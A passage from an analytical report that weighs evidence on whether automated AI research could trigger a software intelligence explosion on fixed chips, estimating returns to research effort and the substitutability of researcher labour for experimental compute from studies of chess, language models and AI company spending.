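Suppose software and research effort have both grown exponentially for a long time. Software's growth rate is proportional to A^(−β) E^λ, and it can stay constant only if the rise in E^λ exactly offsets the rise in A^β. This means that

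λ × growth rate of E = β × growth rate of A

so r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Davidson used this shortcut with the ImageNet figures in 2023.

Real records are less smooth than this. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fits the whole growth law to the data and allows for random variation, including occasional jumps. This method needs at least four data points, which most fields don't have.

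Even a long record may not be enough to estimate λ and β separately. If software and research effort always rise together, the data look the same whether extra researchers help a lot but ideas quickly get harder to find, or both effects are weak. In US data from 1948 to 2014, productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are only about as useful as three for estimating the two exponents separately. The ratio r is easier to estimate, but Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation also depends on the difference between λ and β, so its timing is less certain than the range for r alone suggests.

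### Chess and four other fields

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. In the table, the shortcut is the ratio of growth rates, and the full estimate uses the growth law with random variation.

| Field | Measure of research | Shortcut | Full estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
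| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Authors of papers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The range for chess is this report's own calculation from a standard error of 0.15. Reinforcement learning trains AI through rewards, SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits.

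Chess has by far the best data. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record how much each new version improves its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into the extra computing power that would have produced the same improvement. They had 255 efficiency measurements between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of the tests developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI gives the resulting estimate more weight than the other four and regards it as weak evidence against a software singularity.

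However, tests of a chess program are experiments that use computing, so the chess estimate describes what happens when developers run more tests. It doesn't show how much they would gain from more thinking with the same number of tests, which is closer to the situation of an AI workforce on fixed chips.

For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of software progress. They started with a very vague assumption, a 90 per cent chance that r was between about 0.03 and 37.5, and updated it with that single figure. In computer vision, the result is almost identical to the shortcut's estimate. Chess is the only one of the five fields with a record detailed enough to check the shortcut, and its estimate there was nearly three times too high. Correcting an error of the same size would reduce the vision estimate to about 0.5 (own calculation), but nobody knows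 whether it has such an error.

Only the SAT solver estimate has a range entirely above 1, but its data are especially thin. Erdil and colleagues took the claim that software had contributed at least as much as hardware from another paper's summary, then assumed that hardware doubled every two years.

They also applied their method to the US economy and got an r of about 0.25, but could not establish statistically that the number of researchers had affected productivity. They did find such an effect for chess, though developers may have run more tests when they already had promising ideas, which would distort the estimate.

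### Two answers for language models

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended this work to language models. They counted papers instead of authors and obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent ranges were 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision, 0.380 to 2.708 for reinforcement learning and 1.069 to 3.212 for language models. Taken at face value, the range for language models supports a software singularity.

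Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year and spending on compute at 1.3, while the efficiency of training language models grew at about 1.1, all continuously compounded. They gave compute a weight of 0.67 in research and labour the remaining 0.33. On these figures,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

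(own calculation). For the same field, r is therefore about 1.9 under one measure of research effort and slightly less than 1 under the other. Neither measure is clearly better, because paper counts leave out most of the work of training large models and OpenAI's figures leave out everything the company learned from outsiders.

### The same research without new chips

Both measures come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. On fixed chips, only AI labour would grow. If labour and computing power combine by simple multiplication, r therefore has to be multiplied by labour's weight in research. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about one third, which reduces their estimates from paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6 and the OpenAI-based estimate to about 0.3.

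The size of this correction is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill derived compute's weight from its share of OpenAI's research spending. In 2024, the company spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which gives compute a share of 59 per cent. The share rises to about 75 per cent if the calculation counts only research staff and includes equity and a broader set of research costs. A spending share is a good guide to an input's importance only if the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the market price, which is not true of top researchers or the newest chips.

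Greenblatt guessed how much researchers would slow down with less computing, which implies a weight of 0.6 for labour. With that weight, the estimates from paper counts become 0.7 to 1.1 (own calculation), so returns could again meet the threshold.

Eth and Davidson halved their range to allow for fixed chips. This is a smaller reduction than Ho and Whitfill's, although it accounts for both the loss of easy improvements at larger scales and the lack of additional experiments.

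### Gains that come from scale

Growth in computing may also have made software appear to improve when researchers had found nothing new. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used data on hundreds of models to estimate that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using a single multiplier like this means assuming that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing for small and large models.

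Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. First, they removed modern improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half of the computing. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the real improvement was 7.9-fold.

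They then trained models of different sizes to see which gains grew with scale. The largest such gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In both designs, prediction error falls toward a minimum as training compute C rises, and the distance from that minimum follows a power law:

error above the minimum = a × C^(−α)

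The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster and its advantage grows with size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in training compute more than doubles the Transformer's advantage (own calculation). A Transformer without the later improvements had a similar exponent, 0.089, so those improvements helped by about the same factor at every size tested.

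The gain from a better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more training data also depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the computing that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, which is well below what the largest models used. At that scale, they accounted for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and the new design and the better rule produced 88 per cent of it, measured in doublings. At the scale of their small experiments, a decade of better algorithms might have produced a total gain of only about 20-fold.

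Part of the progress used to estimate r may therefore have come from buying more chips. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer using one unchanged modern design, while its computing grew at the historical rate, would appear to become 63 per cent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but no more efficient when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The 22,000-fold estimate implies that efficiency grew 2.83-fold a year, and an annual gain of 63 per cent would account for almost half of the doublings in that growth. Removing that part would lower the estimate of r for language models from 1.9 to about 1.0, before any allowance for experiments (own calculation).

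A similar problem affects the vision estimate. Erdil and colleagues used a doubling time of nine months, which averages progress across models of different sizes and abilities. The OpenAI study that Davidson used kept the target accuracy fixed and gave a doubling time of 16 months. Using that figure instead reduces the estimate of r from 1.44 to about 0.8 (own calculation).

The experiments behind this argument were very small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the final runs took three days on eight graphics chips. Extending the results to 2023 models meant extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 per cent larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for changes in how performance improves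 with scale and found that they had contributed little. That result is not decisive either, because computing increased over time in its data, which makes the effects of computing and time hard to separate.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better then adds nothing unless training compute also increases. In that case, an automated workforce on fixed chips could invent excellent algorithms but not benefit from them.

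In reply, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large scales because they expected to have more computing every year. If the number of chips had stayed constant, they would have had a stronger reason to look for methods that worked well on those chips. The finding that past gains favoured large scales would then reflect researchers' choice of what to look for rather than a limit on what they could have found.

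The reply is plausible, and a software explosion would begin with far more computing than Gundlach and colleagues used in their experiments. A developer would keep the benefits of the scale it already had and lose only the gains from further growth. But nobody knows how many good methods for a fixed scale are left to find. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, adds that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and check. This would limit how many of them an automated workforce could test.

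### When better developers use less data

Developers with better algorithms may choose to train their models differently, which could also distort the 22,000-fold estimate, as Whitfill (2025) explains in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*.

The statistical model behind the estimate includes how much data each developer used and when, but not how good its methods were compared with those of others at the time. If companies with unusually good methods can beat their rivals with less data, models trained on little data will perform surprisingly well, and the estimated value of data will be too low. Because datasets also grew over the years, some of the improvement from larger datasets will then be counted as better algorithms, and the estimate will overstate algorithmic progress. If the best developers instead used the most data, the estimate will understate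 it.

Whitfill gives one reason to think the estimate is too high. In controlled experiments with fixed algorithms, error falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.37, but the exponent in the observational data is only about 0.04. Since the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, a first calculation implies that the original study overstated the rate about ninefold. The original study attributes the low exponent to the scale of the models in its data.

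A ninefold error would reduce the r of 1.9 for language models to about 0.2, but an error that large seems unlikely. It would mean that algorithms improved by only about 12 per cent a year, or a little more than twofold in seven years (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell about 700-fold over a similar period. Measuring progress against a fixed target avoids most of this selection problem.

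A smaller error could still matter. In one of Whitfill's simulations, true progress was 45 per cent a year, but the estimate was 93 per cent when better methods were moderately correlated with smaller datasets, and 16.5 per cent when the correlation was equally strong in the other direction. Whitfill warns against taking the sizes of these errors too seriously, since they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ. But correcting an overstatement as large as the simulated one would bring an r of 1.9 below the threshold.

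### How much of the progress is better data

Software, as defined here, includes training data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that most algorithmic progress is data progress. If so, most gains came from choosing, cleaning and creating better examples, and new model designs and training methods have mattered less than most people assume.

The evidence up to 2023 only partly supports this. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, but they cite a large comparison that found most older web-text datasets within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency. DCLM's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their newer dataset. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold improvement, which is about 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Even if better data accounted for that whole gap, it would have contributed only about a fifth of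 the total gain, measured in doublings (own calculation).

The 3,360-fold figure is so uncertain that better data could have contributed much more or less than this. Data may also have become more important since 2023, as companies began using more model-written text and practice problems with checkable answers.

The share of progress that comes from data affects estimates of r because the usual measures of research effort leave out most spending on data. A company that pays thousands of experts to write examples uses more human effort every year, but few of those experts publish AI papers. If their work produced much of the improvement, total research effort grew faster than the number of authors, and the true r is lower than estimated.

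This does not rule out a software singularity. Ho and Whitfill suggest that AI could check and filter existing data, write more varied problems and help build practice environments for reinforcement learning. Data work would then be another part of AI research that AI could automate. The loop would weaken mainly where only people, or measurements from the physical world, can supply the information a model needs. Generating and checking data also takes computing power, so with a fixed number of chips, this work would compete for it with experiments and with running the AI systems that do the research.

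### Reasons r could be higher

Most of the corrections so far lower r, but counting research that the estimates leave out could raise it. Neither the number of papers about language nor OpenAI's staff count includes all the research that language models have benefited from. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, an idea that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think a broader measure that includes universities would probably show research effort growing more slowly than OpenAI's. The same software progress would then imply higher returns.

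The effect of a broader count depends on how useful the added research was. Academic groups rarely have enough compute to show that an idea works in a very large model, so some of their papers may contribute little to frontier AI. Counting every AI paper would also include a lot of unrelated research. *Estimating Idea Production* notes that a narrow count often grows faster than a broad one in a young field because it starts from a smaller base, so the choice between them can change r considerably.

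The estimates also leave out much of what developers do after a model's initial training. Gundlach and colleagues cite research that compared the gain from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to the gain from a tenfold increase in initial training compute. If that gain was spread over three years and added to the progress already in the OpenAI calculation, r would rise from 0.96 to about 1.6 (own calculation). This correction is probably too large for fixed chips, because a model that thinks longer uses more inference compute, so the same chips can run fewer copies.

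Chan and colleagues pointed out a gap between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it, which could raise or lower r. The vision and language data measure training compute, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much practice a model needs, so none of the AI estimates measures exactly the r that the simplest version of the feedback loop requires. Training and running compute often fall together, since a better-trained small model can replace a larger one, but the returns to research may differ between them.

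The evidence supports a wide range of values for r around 1 when chips are fixed, and Eth and Davidson's 0.5 to 2 remains reasonable. Values in the lower half of that range seem somewhat more likely if experiments matter as much as Ho and Whitfill's calculation implies. Their estimates from paper counts cannot show that r is above 1 in this case, because they include the benefits of new chips, which researchers would no longer be getting. But the corrections are too uncertain, and the missing software gains too large, to show that r is below 1.

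### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful new evidence would be a detailed record from an AI company, showing its research staff, use of AI agents, experimental compute and spending on data for each year or quarter, along with the compute needed to train a model to several fixed levels of ability. With enough measurements, researchers could test whether the growth law fits AI instead of assuming that it does. Periods when staff and experimental compute grew at different rates would be especially valuable because they would help separate the effects of each.

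A company could also retrain old and new model designs on old and new datasets, using several amounts of compute for each combination. This would show how much progress came from data and how much depended on scale. The runs would have to be much larger than those of Gundlach and colleagues, because an improvement that looks minor in a small model could matter a great deal in a large one.

To avoid the bias Whitfill describes, researchers need cases in which computing changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of a company's algorithms. A late delivery of chips might be one, if it affected some teams and not others. Researchers could instead assign computing at random, as in one of the experiments Ho and Whitfill propose.

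Companies should measure the size of the AI workforce separately, by tracking how much time successive AI systems need on the same chips to complete a fixed set of research tasks. Longer reasoning would increase this chip time, and fewer failed attempts would reduce it. If companies also recorded their research effort, they could directly estimate the returns for running AI researchers and see whether these returns were falling as software improved.

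## Whether better thinking can replace experiments

An AI company with millions of AI researchers and no new chips would have far more ideas than it could test. Its progress would depend on how much those researchers could achieve by thinking harder about a limited number of experiments. The relevant quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute.

### What the experiments cost

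Before a company trains a model for release, it tests changes to the design, data and training method on smaller models. It also does trial runs, often called derisking runs, to check that a method will work in the final training run.

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending on training and research compute from press reports of OpenAI's investor documents. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the research figure was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, and so counted $2 billion for 2024. It added the two amounts because it did not know how OpenAI separated training from research. Of the $5 billion total, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

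Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
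| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is especially uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models the share would be about 12 per cent.

The rest of the money paid for generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released, as well as for testing ideas. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

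Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai, two companies behind the frontier, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from the leaders has not removed the need for experiments. Copying what worked for the leaders might still let such companies spend less on them. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not.

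Experiments might keep their large share of compute even after AI takes over the research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will use 35 per cent of its compute for research experiments and 5 to 10 per cent for running its AI systems.

A company with a fixed stock of chips could move some of them from other uses to experiments, but this would not help for long. If OpenAI had stopped serving customers in 2024 and skipped its final training runs, it could have spent about 50 per cent more on the rest of its research (own calculation), whereas AI labour could grow a thousandfold.

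These spending figures show that companies value experiments highly at today's ratio of researchers to chips, but not what companies would do if thinking became almost free.

### A ceiling on the speed of research

The constant-elasticity formula shows how much a shortage of experiments could matter. With experimental compute C weighted by γ (gamma) and research labour L by the rest, research effort is

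E = [γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Measure everything relative to today, so that C, L and E all start at 1. Now keep C at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, which means that σ is below 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero. Only the compute term remains, and effort approaches

maximum effort = γ^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett cite for US manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts economists' estimates of ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies a ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's effort.

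| ρ | σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.45 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

The table assumes equal weights (own calculation). If compute has two thirds of the weight, roughly as Ho and Whitfill calculated, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 falls to 2.8. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.4, it rises to 9.9. Forethought treats these figures as the pace of progress, but the pace rises in proportion to effort only if λ is 1. With a λ of 0.7, a 5.7-fold rise in effort would raise the pace only 3.4-fold.

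The ceiling also limits how far software can improve before progress slows to its original pace. The rising difficulty of finding ideas divides the growth rate by A^β, and greater effort can multiply it by at most the ceiling raised to the power λ. The two effects cancel when

A = ceiling^r

With a ceiling of 5.7 and r at 1, progress would be back at its starting pace by the time software was 5.7 times better. With r at 2, it would be back at that pace by the time software was 32 times better. Erdil and Barnett may have reasoned similarly when they argued that an elasticity like that of manufacturing would end a software-only loop before software became ten times more efficient. By this calculation, they are right if r is below about 1.3.

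### Why factories may be a poor guide

In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson says he thinks these estimates from other industries are only weak evidence about AI research. They often come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. A software explosion would change the ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range.

The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. In 2003, the economist Charles Jones suggested that this happens because a sudden increase in labour at first leaves workers short of equipment, but people later invent ways of working that use the extra labour better. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks, so σ might soon be close to 1.

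Davidson adds that thinking could in principle replace experiments entirely, because enough AI researchers could work through all the calculations of a neural network in their heads. He does not propose this as a practical method, but even in principle the example is weaker than it looks, because it would not help on fixed chips. The AI researchers also run on chips, and they would need vastly more computing power to imagine an experiment than to run it.

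Davidson gives more weight to an argument about the ceilings themselves. With a ceiling below 10, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make today's software progress ten times faster. He finds this implausible, and he has some doubt about any ceiling below 30. His view draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, such as running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the code. A washing-machine factory would gain much less from similar measures.

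Davidson concludes from this reasoning that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the maximum speed is the quantity in dispute. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

His argument about alternative routes is more persuasive. The constant-elasticity formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input. In practice, a company could concentrate on the kinds of improvement that need the fewest chips, such as better tools around a finished model. But the routes that need little testing, such as making code run faster, may also run out first.

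Davidson expects compute to have little effect early in an explosion and possibly a large effect later. The table above supports this only in part. With 1,000 times as much labour, effort rises 10-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 32-fold at ρ = 0. Both would be large speed-ups, but they already differ by a factor of about three.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 per cent, an estimate he calls very tentative. He defines an explosion here as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without new hardware. Even his preferred range for ρ does not guarantee that such an increase is possible. With ρ at −0.2 and r at 2, progress would return to its starting pace before software had improved about 1,000-fold (own calculation). The explosion he describes therefore requires a ρ closer to zero, a much higher r,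 or experiments that need less compute as software improves.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu looked for evidence in AI companies instead of factories. They started from the growth law and assumed that AI labour grows in proportion to the software level while experimental compute stays fixed. In this model, whether growth can become explosive depends on σ:

- If σ is above 1, r must be above 1. AI labour can make up for the missing experiments, so the condition is the same as in the simplest model.
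- If σ is exactly 1, (1 − γ)r must be above 1. With equal weights, r has to exceed 2, and if compute has two thirds of the weight, r has to exceed 3.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. An unchanging team of human researchers could then produce an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate of r from paper counts was 1.9, for language models, so the difference between the first two conditions matters a great deal. The third condition describes only the eventual outcome, because a loop with σ just below 1 could accelerate for many doublings before then.

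To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used the way companies respond to prices. A company that wants the most research for its money will choose its inputs so that

compute per researcher = constant × (wage / price of compute)^σ

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 1, the company uses twice as much compute per researcher and splits its budget between the two as before. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much compute per researcher, so compute's share of the budget falls.

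Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that companies use about six times as much compute per researcher when its relative price halves. Thinking and compute would then be close enough substitutes for a software explosion to be possible.

They also tried a different definition of the scarce input. Perhaps researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training run, so that the same amount of compute buys fewer useful experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu write the number of these near-frontier experiments as

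experiments = x × research compute / training compute

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With this input, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the standard error of 0.18 (0.42 after allowing for doubts about the data) makes the result statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

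Both answers reflect the same change in company budgets, in which the share spent on researchers fell and the share spent on compute rose. Each unit of compute had become much cheaper relative to wages and companies were buying far more of it, which suggests that compute can replace labour. But each near-frontier experiment had become more expensive, because training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies still devoted more of their budgets to these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

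### How much the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute at most of these companies. They estimated training compute from published models and divided it by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and every year.

The assumption is especially a problem for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments changes only when x does. The data then can't be used to measure how companies adjust that number when prices change, so Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

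The true ratio is probably very different from one to three. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs in 2024, according to Epoch AI's figures. If the error were the same size every year, it would matter little because it would affect only the constant in the equation, but the ratio seems to change. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while its new flagship model took less compute to train than the previous one.

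An elasticity of zero also conflicts with the history of AI if the other assumptions are right. With a constant number of near-frontier experiments and no way to replace them, research effort would have stayed constant too. Software's growth rate should then have fallen steadily, because ideas get harder to find, but software kept improving rapidly. Companies either learned more from smaller experiments, ran more large ones, or replaced some of them with thinking.

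The first estimate is also less secure than it appears. The table lists the results Whitfill and Wu got when they changed the data or the method.

| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only data from 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
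| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and 2.58 is above it. With equal weights, 0.89 implies a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's research effort (own calculation). The standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could be 1 or slightly more. Changing how the price of compute is calculated therefore turns a clear case for substitution into an ambiguous one.

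The data are rough in other ways too, since the headcounts include staff who do no research and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu think the data are better for the first calculation. But adding the size of training runs to the equation greatly changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if compute alone were the right input.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. This is fair, because the estimates don't show that limited compute would stop a software explosion, but they also give little reason to assume that it wouldn't.

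### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, an effect separate from the increase in AI labour considered so far. If software becomes twice as good, a company can train a model of a given ability with half the compute, so it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

The bottleneck could disappear entirely if doubling the software level doubled both the number of AI researchers and the number of useful experiments. In the constant-elasticity formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output, whatever the value of σ. Research effort would then be proportional to A again, and r would only have to exceed 1. Whether thinking can replace experiments would no longer matter, because neither input would become scarce.

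Whether more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments depends on which experiments they need. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten training runs as large as its biggest. If software efficiency doubles, it can do 20 runs that each match the ability of its old best model. But the company can also use the better software to make its next best model more capable. An experiment on a model of that new standard takes as much compute as before, so the company can still run only ten.

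Chan and colleagues regard this as the central uncertainty about compute. They think the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they say nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

Fixed hardware would at least keep the number of near-frontier experiments from falling. In the past, each of these experiments needed more compute mainly because companies kept using more chips for their largest models. If the number of chips stopped growing, the largest training run would soon stop growing too, and the number of near-frontier experiments would stay roughly constant.

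A company could also stop making its flagship model more capable for a while and use each software improvement to run AI researchers of the same ability on less compute. If it also tested new ideas on models of that ability, the same hardware would support more researchers and more experiments. The company could later use the larger workforce to develop a more capable model.

This strategy works best if the compute needed for experiments and the compute needed for thinking fall at similar rates, which may not happen. Most experiments involve training a model, while thinking means running one. If better software cut the compute needed to run a model to a tenth, but the compute needed to train one only to half, experiments would become scarce relative to thinking. With a low σ, the pace of research would then depend mainly on how fast training became more efficient.

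In the Forethought note, Davidson raises another objection to the near-frontier argument. He writes that over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments had been essential, software progress should have slowed.

This is good evidence that progress doesn't strictly require near-frontier experiments. But it doesn't show that progress could continue with a fixed total amount of compute, because researchers had more compute every year. They may have needed ever larger experiments, even if those experiments grew more slowly than the largest models.

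Cheaper experiments would also lower Whitfill and Wu's first estimate, because the effective price of research compute would have fallen faster than the rental price of chips. If software improved as fast as compute became cheaper relative to wages, their σ of 2.58 would fall to about 1.8 (own calculation), which is still above 1.

### Learning from small models

Researchers could learn more from small experiments instead of reducing the compute that large ones need. They already do this with scaling laws, which are formulas that are fitted to the performance of small models and predict how larger ones will perform. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that further research might improve the method. They also warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at increasingly large scales.

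Results from small models sometimes hold for large ones, but not always. The Muon optimiser worked on the tiny models of the NanoGPT contest and then on very large ones. But a researcher who compared the Transformer with the LSTM only once, at a small size, would have underestimated the Transformer.

Testing at several sizes would have helped, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale even among small models. A researcher who knew to look for this could have predicted a large advantage without training a large model. The prediction would still have been uncertain, because a small error in the measured trend grows large when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Small models may also lack some abilities entirely, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

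A software explosion requires extrapolation to improve along with the rest of the software. Even if researchers can extrapolate well today, a constant x in Whitfill and Wu's equation raises the number of useful experiments once but doesn't let it keep growing.

In the extreme case where σ is zero, experiments alone determine research effort. If each 1 per cent improvement in software raises x by s per cent, the growth law implies that growth accelerates when r × s is above 1. With r at 1.5, s has to exceed two thirds, so each doubling of software must cut the compute needed for an informative experiment by more than 37 per cent. After ten doublings at that rate, an experiment would need about a hundredth as much compute as before (own calculation).

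Researchers might be able to keep using smaller test models for a while. If they need tests at a hundredth of full size today, ten doublings would bring that down to a ten-thousandth. But the test models would eventually be too small for researchers to learn anything about the large ones, and the number of useful experiments could then grow only in some other way.

### Choosing better experiments

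Research taste is the skill of judging which ideas are worth testing. It could matter a lot if chips are scarce, because a researcher with good taste learns more from the same number of experiments.

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives taste its own place in its takeoff model. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments researchers can run, and taste determines how much progress they get from each one. In a simplified form,

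research effort = taste × number of experiments

Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, and the ceiling in the constant-elasticity formula applies only to the number of experiments. Better taste can therefore raise research effort even after additional labour has stopped doing so. For growth to accelerate with a constant number of experiments, taste has to meet the same condition as extrapolation, and improvements in the two could add up.

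The main estimate of how much researcher quality matters comes from Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to the Forethought note, they asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. The median answer was six times faster. If taste accounted for the whole gain, the ceiling would rise from 5.7 to about 34 (own calculation), close to the minimum that Davidson finds plausible.

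Eight guesses are weak evidence, and the question was about researcher quality in general. A brilliant researcher may also write better code or manage people better. Still, the manufacturing estimates of ρ describe what happens when a factory adds more workers of the same kind, whereas an AI workforce would also become smarter. This is a strong reason not to apply those estimates directly to AI research.

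AI shows some signs of acquiring this skill. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an Anthropic comparison in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. However, choosing the better option somewhat more often is a much smaller improvement than making research six times faster, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite research that found weaknesses in AI's taste. GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of similar trials in METR's NanoGPT test, and it too seemed to be using experiments to make up for a shortage of good ideas.

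Better selection also has a limit. If one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement, a researcher who could recognise the successful ones in advance would make progress at most 20 times faster with the same chips. Going faster than that would require ideas that bring larger improvements. Superhuman AI might well have such ideas, but estimates based on human researchers can't show how good they would be.

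### Trials inside AI companies

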